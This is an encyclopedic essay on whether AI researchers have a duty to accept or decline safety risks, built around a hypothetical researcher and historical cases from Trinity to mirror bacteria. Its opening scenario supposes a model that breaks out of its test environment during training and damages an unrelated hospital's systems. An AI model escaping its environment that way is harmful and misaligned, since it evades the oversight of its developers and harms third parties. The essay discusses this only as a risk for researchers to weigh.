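# Professional duties of AI researchers to accept or decline safety risks

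## What it means to accept or decline a risk at work

Professional ethics deals with what people owe others because of the work they do, including when that work is dangerous. Doctors, engineers and scientists sometimes take risks themselves or put other people at risk. Philosophers, professional societies and the workers disagree about when duty requires someone to go ahead or to stop. AI researchers now face the same disagreement about their own work.

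In a hypothetical case, Ines works for a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Her manager asks her to start a training run, the often weeks-long computation in which a model learns. Both have read the plan. Ines thinks there is about one chance in a thousand that the model, while practising computer tasks, will break out of its test environment and damage the systems of a hospital with no connection to the company. Her manager thinks the chance is much lower and wants the run to begin on Monday.

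Ines has to answer two questions that are easily confused: who bears the risk, and whether her duty is to accept or decline it. A personal risk falls on the researcher, and could be injury, illness, or loss of job, money or reputation. An imposed risk falls on other people because of the researcher's work. Her duty may be to accept or to decline either kind of risk.

A firefighter who enters a burning house to look for a child accepts a personal risk, and most people think her job obliges her to. Duty can also require someone to decline a personal risk. A rescue diver with a faulty air supply ought to stay in the boat, even if he is willing to dive, because if he drowns he can't save anyone and his colleagues will have to go in after him. When the risk falls on other people, the familiar duty is to decline it. A mechanic who finds worn brakes on a school bus, for example, must not sign the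 bus out. But some jobs include a duty to put others at some risk. An ambulance driver who takes a heart patient through a red light endangers everyone at the crossing, but he would be doing his job badly if he waited at every light.

Ines sees herself as the mechanic, but her manager, who expects the model to speed up medical research, may see her as the ambulance driver. Much of the argument among AI researchers is about which comparison fits.

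### How one kind of risk turns into the other

If Ines declines, she no longer puts the hospital at risk herself, but the company may take her off the project or dismiss her. Declining to impose a risk on others usually means accepting a personal risk. In one case, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States recognised that engineers who objected to a product would probably lose their jobs if they refused to help make it.

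*Balancing, Shielding, Filtering* (Russell, 2025) recounts how Linda Keen, the head of Canada's nuclear safety regulator, declined a risk. In November 2007 her inspectors found that the cooling pumps of the Chalk River reactor in Ontario, then shut for maintenance, lacked emergency generators that could survive an earthquake. Keen kept the reactor closed. She put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards tolerate. The prime minister and the minister of natural resources pressed her to let it restart, but she refused. Parliament overruled her with an emergency law, and the reactor restarted while the repairs went on. Nothing went wrong. The government removed Keen from her post soon afterwards.

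Keen declined a risk to the public and suffered for it herself. Her refusal also harmed other people, because Chalk River was one of a handful of reactors in the world that made the isotopes hospitals use for scans and cancer treatment, and within weeks the shortage was worse than anyone had expected. So a person who declines one imposed risk may leave others exposed to a different one. Russell assumes for the sake of argument that Parliament weighed the two dangers correctly, and still thinks Keen was right, because her job was to judge nuclear safety and elected politicians were responsible for weighing it against everything else. Ines is in a harder position. Her figure is also one in a thousand, but it is her own guess, and she has no agreed standard to compare it with and no legislature ready to make the decision for her.

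The exchange may also bias Ines's judgment. She faces a difficult choice by Monday only if she concludes that the risk is serious, which is a reason to be wary if she or her manager says it is negligible. But the exchange is usual, not universal. A researcher with savings and three other job offers risks little by refusing, and one whom the public admires for refusing may even gain.

### Duties, permissions and what lies beyond them

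A duty is something a person does wrong to omit, such as repaying a debt. A permitted act is one she may do or leave undone without doing wrong, such as taking the stairs instead of the lift. In 1958 the philosopher J. O. Urmson argued that sorting acts into duties, permitted acts and prohibited acts leaves something out. His example was a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save the people around him. Nobody could have blamed him for not doing it, but calling the act merely permitted misses what is good about it. Philosophers call acts that are good but go beyond duty supererogatory. *Supererogation* (2013), in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics, also includes minor favours. Covering a colleague's night shift so that she can go to a wedding would be one.

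Whether a costly refusal is a duty or supererogatory matters a great deal to Ines, since in the first case others may blame her for starting the run and in the second they may only admire her for not doing so. Philosophers disagree about where the line falls and even about whether there is one. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) sets out three positions:

- Some deny the category altogether, on the ground that whatever is best to do is required.
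- Others hold that certain good acts would be duties if something did not lift the requirement. John Rawls took this line: supererogatory acts would normally be required "were it not for the loss or risk involved for the agent himself."
- A third group holds that such acts lie outside duty entirely and get their special worth from being optional.

If personal risk is what excuses Ines, as in Rawls's version, then anything that lowers the risk, such as a law against dismissing people who refuse, weakens her excuse and may turn an admirable act into an ordinary duty. The excuse also has a limit, because a person can be generous only with her own safety. Risking a stranger's hospital, however bravely, is not a sacrifice on Ines's part.

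People who make a sacrifice for moral reasons are not reliable judges of whether duty required it. Many say they only did what they had to, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, though they would probably not expect the same of everyone else. A researcher who says after leaving her job that she had no choice may be describing her conscience accurately and still have done more than her duty required.

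### Duties that come with a job

A role obligation is a duty that a person has only because of the role she holds. The philosopher Michael Hardimon, quoted in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2012), adds that the function of the role determines what the obligation contains. Parents are the standard example, since they have a duty to feed and protect their own children that they do not have to the neighbours' children.

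A code of conduct is the written rules that a profession or an employer sets for its members. Many of these rules would bind anyone, such as the rule against taking bribes, but others make sense only for people in a particular role. In 1973, a client on trial for one murder told two lawyers in New York State where he had hidden the bodies of two more victims. The lawyers' code required them to keep a client's secrets, and they kept silent for months while the parents begged for news. Many lawyers praised them, but members of the public sent death threats. Russell thinks they were obliged to keep quiet, but that their unease was appropriate.

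A professional virtue is a character trait that a profession needs to serve its purpose. Honesty is one for accountants, because readers can't trust accounts if the accountant will change a figure to please the owner. Some writers put character before codes of conduct because no rule can list every situation that calls for honesty.

### Sharing in a wrong, and refusing to

If it is wrong to take this risk with other people's hospitals, the company would commit the wrong and Ines would help. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong committed by others that a person acquires by contributing to it. A friend who drives burglars to a house is complicit in the burglary, even if he stays in the car.

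Responsibility for a harmful act comes in degrees. In *Dual use and the ethical responsibility of scientists*, Ehni (2008) distinguishes four: knowingly contributing to the act, causing or encouraging someone else to do it, making third parties more tolerant of it, and merely dissenting when others condemn it. He also considers a scientist who publishes a way to make a bacterium more dangerous, which a criminal then uses. Ehni compares the scientist to someone who leaves a pile of stones lying about. That person has not paid anyone to break a window, but if he should have known that people nearby were looking for stones to throw, he was negligent and bears a low degree of responsibility. On this scale, Ines would bear a high degree of responsibility, since she would start the run herself, aware of the risk. A colleague who published the training method two years ago would bear much less,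 and a colleague who maintains the payroll system almost none.

Conscientious refusal is declining a task on moral grounds while accepting the consequences of declining. A barman refuses in this sense if he will not serve another drink to a customer holding car keys and takes the reprimand from his manager. Hiding in the cellar until the customer gave up would not count. The NSPE has considered an engineer who is willing to finish a munitions project but wants to tell the firm that he will take no more of them. His refusal differs from resignation because he declines one kind of work but keeps his job.

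### From raising a concern to telling outsiders

Ines has more choices than pressing the button or walking out. They run roughly from mild to drastic, and people who argue about what researchers should do often have different ones in mind.

The lowest step is to voice a concern. The researcher writes to her manager, or to someone who can overrule him, with her reasons and her estimate of the risk. Concerns have more influence when many people share them. PhD students at the Stanford AI Lab recalled that more than 4,000 Google employees signed an open letter against Project Maven, a contract to develop AI that would analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and that Google announced soon after that it would not continue. The timing is consistent with the letter having influenced the decision, but Google may have had other reasons.

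The next option is to refuse the task but keep the job. Ines will not start this run, but she will come to work on Tuesday. Chiodo's *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the notes of a course he has taught to Cambridge mathematicians since 2016, traces how an objection becomes a refusal and leads to a threat of dismissal. AAC&U's *Why STEM Students Need to Learn Design Refusal* defends teaching engineers to turn down harmful projects, but grants that refusal is not always the best response, because an engineer's job is to solve problems and stopping at every hint of trouble would solve none.

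Resigning ends a researcher's contribution to everything the company does, as Jacob Coxon ended his to the AI company Anthropic in 2026. The economist Albert Hirschman called this exit and contrasted it with voice, which means objecting from within. According to the summary in Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a person who leaves is no longer complicit and may push the group to change by showing her dissatisfaction, while voice is often more stressful and demands more of her. Leaving is therefore not always harder than staying to object, nor is it always more responsible. In a case about a government engineer who thought a project unsafe, the NSPE board held that he should refuse to issue the permit but stay on the project, because if he left he would lose the power his position gave him to protect the public.

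The furthest step Ines could take is disclosure to outsiders, with or without resigning. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, distinguishes reporting to the supervising authorities from reporting to the public through the media, and thinks the latter raises the most ethical questions. The NSPE board has drawn a similar distinction. When a project endangers the public, its code requires engineers to withdraw and report to the proper authorities, but whether to campaign publicly is a matter of personal conscience. Employers demote, bully and fire people who disclose, and some whistleblowers go to prison, which leads Boot to ask whether disclosure is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

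Two reasons for disclosing can support different actions. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* contrasts the view that disclosure is justified when it leads to the prevention of serious harm with a view based on how guilt is distributed. If Ines mainly wants to keep the hospital safe, a quiet resignation achieves little and a call to a regulator may achieve a lot. If she mainly wants no part in a wrong, resignation may be enough. On the same account, a whistleblower must also justifiably believe that she has found serious legal or moral wrongdoing, and Ines and her manager disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand gamble is wrongdoing.

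### Who AI researchers are

People can be responsible only for what they can control, Ehni argues, and "AI researcher" covers people who control very different things.

Pretraining staff build the large general model from which later versions derive. They choose its data and size and can often delay or stop a training run, though executives usually decide whether to start one. Safety staff develop training methods and safeguards meant to make a model behave as intended. They can reduce a risk directly or warn that a safeguard is too weak, but a company may release the model over their objection. Evaluation staff test what a model can do, including what malicious users could do with it. They influence decisions through what they report, so a softened report can do as much damage as a careless training run. Product staff decide who gets the model, which tools it can use and what the company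 monitors, so they affect how much of a danger reaches people outside the company. These jobs overlap, and a junior engineer in any of them controls far less than the head of the team.

Most academic researchers lack the computing power to train frontier models, but they have more freedom to choose their questions and decide what to publish. They lose nearly all control over their work once they publish it. The Stanford students pointed out that researchers must apply for access to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and suggested a similar requirement for code and trained models with dangerous uses.

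Ehni lists four duties that a scientist might have, and they fit this division of labour quite well. Pretraining staff are best placed to stop some lines of research, evaluators to look ahead for harmful uses, and academics to keep dangerous results secret. All of them can carry out the fourth duty, which is to warn the public authorities. But Ehni also thinks that these duties together are far too heavy for individuals, and that scientists and governments should set up joint bodies to take on most of them. Such a body would do for Ines some of what Parliament did for Keen.

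### The answers on offer

There are several views about what Ines should do on Monday. The most minimal is that her profession adds nothing to the duties of anyone who might hurt a stranger. A second is that her role gives her further duties, much as engineering codes require engineers to put public safety first. A third is that she should do what an honest and courageous researcher would do in her place. A fourth is that her duties come from her profession's social contract, a supposed bargain in which society gives researchers money, freedom or standing and may expect them to take some personal risk in return.

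AI researchers disagree about what Ines should do. Some say that nobody should now build frontier AI and that she should refuse to help. Others say that she should stay, because the models will be safer if people who share her worries train them. The dispute is partly about whether her refusal would change anything if a colleague is ready to start the run in her place, and partly about whether researchers and the public can still renegotiate the terms on which anyone takes such risks.

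## Cases in which scientists and engineers accepted or refused a risk to others

Scientists and engineers made choices like Ines's long before anyone trained an AI model. Eight episodes come up repeatedly in arguments about what researchers owe the public. In these eight, the danger was mainly to other people, unlike cases in which scientists risked themselves, for instance by testing vaccines on themselves.

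### The Trinity test

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to think about how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made enough nuclei fuse, the heat might start fusion in the surrounding air and spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes an interview in which Hans Bethe, who was also there, recalled that the idea caused great excitement.

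Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the American bomb, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that they decided they had to go on, because German physicists might be building a bomb for Hitler, but would try to work out the size of the risk in the meantime. Bethe did a first calculation and found the danger incredibly unlikely. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who did a much more careful calculation at Los Alamos.

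Fusion can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, and most of that radiation escapes because air is so transparent to it. Wherever Konopinski and his colleagues were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made the danger look greatest, and they still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. At the closest point, losses were only about 1.6 times gains, but to reach that point a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than fifty metres in radius to about a hundred billion degrees. The Trinity bomb was roughly a hundred million times too weak to do that.

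Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a nuclear reaction to spread through the air, but they mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates their report to April 1946. They ended it by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

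That sentence has become well known among people who worry about AI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, quotes it and writes that the project went on to the Trinity test despite the remaining doubt. But the United States exploded the Trinity bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, nine months before the date on the report, so nobody could have read the sentence before the test. The sentence is still some evidence of how sure the physicists were, because three people who had thought hard about the problem wanted more work on it even after three atomic explosions had left the atmosphere intact.

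Bethe was certain that the test would not destroy the world. He told Horgan that on the day of the test he worried only that the initiator, a part he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether the test would destroy the world, which at first did not please General Leslie Groves, the officer in charge of the project, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021). Groves had ordered the test for the 16th because President Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam and needed to know whether he had a working bomb. Oppenheimer had brought the problem to Compton, but Compton seems to have known less about the answer than the physicists who worked for him. Bethe said that Compton never saw the calculations and was still haunted by the idea years later.

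The best-known number in this case also comes from Compton. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had told her it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. According to her account, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculation put it slightly lower.

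Probably nobody calculated such a figure. Kent (2003) points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Konopinski and his colleagues argued from physical principles that the reaction would not spread. They gave no probability, and one can't be derived from their results. But Kent infers that Compton did state the figure, because he never corrected Buck even though she had made him sound willing to gamble with the planet. Bethe gave two inconsistent explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, but in 2000 he suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Horgan's article changes the odds to one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the figure Buck reported.

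If Compton did say it, the figure is worthless as physics, but it shows what risk he was willing to take. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Kent found physicists reasoning no more carefully half a century later. Before a new particle collider started up at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people asked whether it could produce a form of matter that would consume the earth. One group of physicists had good theoretical reasons to think it could not, but they also wrote that an upper limit of about one in ten thousand on the chance left "a comfortable margin of error". They dropped the remark after Kent criticised it. He recommends that people agree on an acceptable limit well before anyone wants to run such an experiment, and that the debate include experts with no stake in it.

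Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the Trinity physicists with taking the worry seriously but thinks they checked it under poor conditions. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, and people who wanted the bomb for their country had a motive to find it safe. Ord would have liked a separate team to look for the strongest arguments against going ahead. He also doubts that the chance of a serious mistake was below one in a hundred, because the same laboratory made one later. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, its scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield five megatons, but it yielded three times as much because a kind of lithium they had assumed was inert reacted. This is a good reason to distrust a single calculation. A threefold error in 1945 could have erased the 1.6-to-1 margin, but it would not have led to disaster, because the bomb was a hundred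 million times too weak.

The people who ran the project accepted a risk on behalf of everyone alive. They checked the risk and were probably right that it was negligible, but they told almost none of the people whose lives were at stake.

### Rotblat and Wiener

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos before the test, after learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat, a Pole who came with the British team in 1944, had persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one. *Rotblat Account* describes his "disagreeable shock" in March 1944, when he heard Groves remark that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. He stayed because he couldn't be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut, as he explained in an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He learned late in 1944 that they had given up long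 before, and he resigned and left before Christmas.

Rotblat took a considerable personal risk in leaving. American officials showed the head of the British team a thick dossier that made Rotblat out to be a spy. His belongings vanished on the train journey home, and the authorities forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was going, according to *Rotblat* (2009). A colleague who had also joined because of Hitler might have reconsidered if Rotblat had been free to explain. The project went on without him and tested a bomb about seven months later.

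Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. That may be true, but the authorities demanded silence, so anyone else who left for the same reason might have gone unnoticed. Rotblat spent the rest of his career on medical physics and on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

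Rotblat thought that one particular danger justified weapons work, and he stopped when that danger was gone. Bethe reasoned similarly after the war. Kalichman and Bulger relate in *Topics* that he refused to help develop the hydrogen bomb because he saw no imminent war that called for it. He later worked on it after all.

After the Second World War, a researcher at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for a paper he had written for the government that was relevant to controlled missiles. In his reply, Wiener (1947) acknowledged that scholars normally share their papers, but he refused because the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had convinced him that supplying information was no longer always innocent. He published the letter in *The Atlantic Monthly* so that other scientists could think about what they would do in his place.

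The paper belonged to a government organisation, and Wiener told the researcher that he was free to ask for it there. He admitted that the man could get it with enough effort, so his refusal to share past work was only a symbolic protest. He could withhold future work more effectively, and he wrote that he did not expect to publish anything more that "irresponsible militarists" could use to do damage. According to the New York Review of Books, he afterwards kept away from both government and industry and spent much of his time educating the public about new technology.

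Wiener's refusal soon drew criticism. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a Trotskyist weekly, called the refusal honourable but of limited use, and conceded that people with lower moral standards than Wiener's had attacked it with better logic. If the purpose was to delay missiles, the critics had a point, since missile work continued. But Wiener could also have wanted to avoid contributing to the weapons himself, or to weaken the assumption that scientists give colleagues whatever they request. A published letter can serve both purposes even if the engineer gets the paper from somebody else.

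### The BART engineers

Rotblat and Wiener objected to what others meant to do with their work, whereas three engineers at the Bay Area Rapid Transit district (BART) wanted their project to succeed but thought it wasn't yet safe. In the early 1970s, BART was finishing a railway around San Francisco on which computers and electronic signals, rather than drivers, would control the trains. The engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, came to believe that the contractor had not tested the control system properly and that BART was not supervising the contractor well enough.

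They raised this with their managers, in writing and in person, and got little response. In late 1971 they went to Daniel Helix, a member of BART's board of directors, who took up their case. An outside consultant wrote a report supporting them, and the dispute reached the newspapers. The board sided with the managers. The managers found out who had talked, and in March 1972 BART dismissed all three engineers.

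The railway opened in September. On 2 October, a faulty electronic component sent the wrong speed command to a train approaching the end of the line at Fremont. The train sped up instead of slowing down, ran off the end of the track and injured several people. The engineers had complained about testing and supervision in general rather than about that component, so the crash supports their overall judgment more than any specific prediction.

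The engineers sued BART, and in January 1975 their professional society, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), filed a friend-of-the-court brief. The IEEE asked the court to treat the duty to protect the public as an implied part of every engineer's contract, so that an employer who dismissed an engineer for carrying out that duty would be breaking the contract. The court never ruled on the idea, because the engineers settled soon afterwards for a modest sum. They had weakened their case by at first denying to their managers that they had gone to the board. In 1978 the IEEE gave them an award for service in the public interest.

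The IEEE's support was unusual and set an example, but it came almost three years after the three men had lost their jobs. A researcher deciding whether to speak up could not have counted on it. The men's denial of their part in the matter was understandable when their jobs were at stake, but it later weakened their position in court. It also means that they only partly fit the idea of conscientious refusal, which involves declining openly and accepting the consequences.

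### Parnas and missile defence

David Parnas objected to a missile defence system at a much earlier stage, when it hardly existed. In 1983 President Reagan announced a programme to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative. Two years later the organisation in charge of it offered Parnas, a well-known software engineer, a thousand dollars a day to join a panel of computing advisers. He had advised the navy for years and had no objection to military work. He resigned in June 1985, soon after the panel first met, and sent a set of short essays explaining why. *American Scientist* published them that autumn as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

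On technical grounds, Parnas argued that the missile-defence system might conceivably work, but that no one could ever have good reason to rely on it. New software always contains mistakes, and programmers find many of them only when people put it to real use. Missile-defence software would have to tell warheads from decoys that the enemy had designed and could change without notice. Nobody could test it under real conditions short of a nuclear war, which would be over within an hour or so, too soon for anyone to repair the software. Because the United States could not rely on the system, it would keep its own missiles, and the Soviet Union would build more in case the system worked.

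Other specialists disagreed. A panel that continued the work reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if designers divided the system into largely independent parts instead of relying on one enormous program. The programme went on until 1993 without producing the shield Reagan had described. Since nobody built the system, its history doesn't settle who was right about the software.

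The professional argument is separate, and it is the reason ethicists still discuss the case. Some of Parnas's colleagues privately shared his doubts but thought the money would pay for useful research in computer science. He considered this unprofessional, because an engineer who takes a client's money has to ask whether the work can solve the client's problem, and should say so if it can't, even when the client is happy to go on paying. In a 1987 article he called participation in the programme a violation of professional responsibility. On his view, an expert can do wrong by staying on a project even if he never builds anything dangerous, because his presence helps to persuade the public that the project is sound. That charge doesn't apply to a colleague who honestly thought the software feasible, since he was not misleading anyone.

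### The Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. Each booster was built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them so that hot gas could not escape. Engineers had found damaged rings, with soot behind them, on boosters recovered from earlier flights. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned a senior manager in a memo that a joint failure could kill people.

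On the evening of 27 January 1986, the temperature forecast for the next morning's launch in Florida was below freezing. The coldest previous launch, at 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), had shown the worst leakage past a ring. Cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch below 53 degrees. NASA officials objected strongly and pointed to weaknesses in the data, including a leak on a much warmer flight. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to talk privately. A senior executive told the head of engineering to think like a manager instead of an engineer, and the managers then voted to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, and a vice-president in Utah signed it instead.

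Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated found that the top officials responsible for the launch had not known of the engineers' objection. Boisjoly gave the commission his memos and testified. Colleagues shunned him afterwards, and he left the company in poor health. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him a prize for scientific freedom and responsibility.

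Much of the later argument is about the burden of proof. Usually a contractor had to show that the shuttle was safe to fly, but that evening the engineers felt they had to prove it was unsafe, and their data couldn't prove that. Boisjoly did what an engineer in his position could easily do. He warned early and in writing, and he argued against the launch until his managers stopped listening. He did not call the astronauts or the newspapers, and it is hard to say he should have, because he had a few hours at most and no reason to expect strangers to believe him over NASA. The crew had accepted the ordinary dangers of spaceflight but not this one, because nobody had told them about it.

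### The pause on recombinant DNA

The researchers who called for a pause in genetic engineering in 1974 could stop their own work without anyone's permission. They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, producing what biologists call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had prepared to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in some laboratory animals. Berg put off the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard of the plan and asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread among people.

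Others had similar worries about other experiments, and after a 1973 conference participants asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg led the resulting group. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. By most accounts researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and worked out how to resume the experiments. They matched safety measures to the estimated danger of each kind of experiment, so a risky one would need a sealed laboratory or a bacterium too weak to live outside the laboratory. The following year the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines that took a similar approach.

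Kalichman and Bulger present Asilomar as a model of professional self-governance, and credit the pause with giving politicians and the public time to assess the dangers. They date the call for the pause to the 1975 meeting, but it had been in force for months by then, and most of the meeting was about how to end it. The participants were mostly molecular biologists, and the organisers limited the discussion to laboratory safety, excluding biological weapons.

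The feared epidemics never happened. Authorities relaxed the rules within a few years as evidence accumulated that most of the experiments were safe, and the absence of disasters since then suggests that the original danger was small. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, because Berg and his colleagues knew far less in 1974 and gave up only some months of work on some experiments. A pause is easier to defend when it delays little work and researchers use it to learn more about the risk.

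### Mirror bacteria

Biologists made a stronger request in December 2024. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody had made one, but chemists could already make some mirror-image proteins and pieces of DNA, and a few laboratories hoped eventually to build a whole mirror cell.

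In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe. The molecules of such bacteria would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect mirror bacteria. Viruses and other natural enemies that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack them either. If mirror bacteria could find enough food, they might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop them. The biologists did not object to making mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

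Some of the biologists were giving up their own research. Adamala, for example, had been working towards a mirror cell before she became convinced of the danger. But most researchers had to give up little, because few had invested much in the idea. The biologists thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade and a great deal of money. Their case for the danger rests on theory and on experiments with separate molecules, since the only direct test would be to make the organism.

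The call has no legal force. Its signatories estimate that nobody in 2026 is close to being able to defy it, so it has not yet had its hardest test, a laboratory that wants to do the work and could finish it within a year. In practice, researchers disagree about how early in the work to stop. In 2025, for example, they were arguing about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make useful molecules cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror bacterium.

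### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who raised the danger | Stage of the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Physicists inside the project | Three years before the test | Leaders had it checked and went ahead |
| Rotblat | One physicist | During development | Work continued |
| Wiener | One mathematician | After he had done the work | Missile work continued |
| BART | Three engineers | Months before opening | BART dismissed them and opened the railway |
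| Parnas | One software engineer | Early research | The programme continued |
| Challenger | A group of engineers | The night before launch | Managers overruled them |
| Recombinant DNA | Leading researchers in the field | Early experiments | Researchers paused, then adopted rules |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists | Years before it is possible | Some researchers stopped; the rest is open |

The two calls that other researchers heeded were both collective, but acting together can't fully explain their success, because the Thiokol engineers also objected as a group. Those engineers needed somebody else to call off the launch. Berg and his colleagues were asking people to hold back from experiments that Berg's group also wanted to do, and they had the standing to persuade the rest of a small field. They also had no launch date, customer or enemy who might get there first. With so few cases,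 nobody can say how much of their success came from acting together and how much from having little to lose.

An early objection is easier to act on, as with mirror bacteria, but the evidence for it is weak, and critics can call it speculation. By the time Boisjoly had damaged rings to show, NASA had a shuttle on the launch pad. Yet Parnas objected early without success, while Teller raised his worry three years before the test and the people in charge gave it their full attention. Perhaps Teller's worry was easy to heed because a few good physicists could resolve it, and their answer let the project continue. Nobody knows what Compton and Oppenheimer would have done if Konopinski had found that the air might burn.

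Ines's position partly resembles both Berg's and Boisjoly's. She could raise a general worry about training runs with her colleagues months in advance, but Monday's run is already scheduled, and a manager wants it to begin.

These cases are all famous, so they are a poor guide to how often objectors are right. Suppose a thousand engineers in some industry each warn that a different product is unsafe, their managers overrule them all, and ten of the products fail. Newspapers and ethics courses will cover the ten engineers whose warnings came true. A student who reads only about those ten will think that overruling engineers nearly always leads to disaster, even though 990 of the products didn't fail. The managers may still have been wrong to take the risk, but we can't tell that from the famous cases.

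Famous cases also tend to leave out successful objections. When an engineer objects to a weak bolt and her manager has it replaced, no accident follows and the case doesn't become well known. Famous cases therefore probably exaggerate how often employers ignore or punish people who speak up. They also leave out most of the people who had doubts and signed anyway. Nobody could study a case in which a risk like the one Teller raised came true, because nobody would have survived if the atmosphere had caught fire.

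## The view that researchers have no special duty

Wiener and Rotblat acted as though scientists were responsible for what other people did with their work. A simpler view is that a researcher's job gives her no extra duties to strangers, so she owes them only what a plumber or a bus driver does. She must not injure them carelessly, must keep her promises, and must help in an emergency when she can do so without much sacrifice.

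The best reason to accept this view is that a special duty needs a source. Parenthood is one, but understanding a danger better than anyone else doesn't give a researcher a new kind of duty. Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, compares the researcher to a bystander who is the only person close enough to save a drowning child. The bystander must save the child, but only because anyone standing there would have to. Similarly, a researcher who alone sees how a training run could go wrong ought to tell someone, just as a cleaner who noticed the danger ought to.

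Under this view, Ines still may not put a hospital at risk without good reason. But she has no extra duties, such as searching for remote misuses of her work or taking larger personal risks than other people must.

### Bridgman's argument

In 1947, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer and won the 1946 Nobel Prize, published an essay called "Scientists and Social Responsibility". Many physicists then felt responsible for the atomic bomb, and Bridgman thought the feeling was turning into a demand that scientists make sure society uses their discoveries well. As Jalloh explains, he objected that if scientists owe society control over the uses of their work, then society has a right to demand it and to punish those who fail. Bridgman denied that society had any such right. He saw society as a collection of individuals, each entitled to be left alone, and he didn't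 think a person's unusual ability gave his neighbours a claim on his labour. Politicians could already control atomic energy by choosing which research to fund and which industries to regulate.

He also thought the demand would damage science. He wrote that understanding nature takes everything a scientist has, so "man can dare to accept no handicaps." This could mean that knowledge is worth any sacrifice, which is hard to believe, or that the burden on scientists would do more harm than it prevented, which is at least possible. Jalloh prefers a third reading, on which moral and political values have no place inside science, and compares a scientist to a chess player who makes a weak move to teach her opponent something. She may have a good reason, but it isn't a chess reason. This reading gives Ines little help, because a moral reason not to start the run still applies to her as a person,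 even if it has no place in science.

Bridgman considered consequences in his own life. He measured how plutonium behaves under high pressure for the Manhattan Project, and in 1955 he signed a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein that urged peace in the face of the hydrogen bomb. In March 1946, before the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe about the possibility that the ocean would explode. He pointed out that an explosion would hardly matter to "a world of dead men." He worried more that the ocean would not explode, and that the public would later learn how weak the scientists' reasons for confidence had been and turn against science. He accepted that scientists could choose to take on responsibility, but he objected to others imposing it on them.

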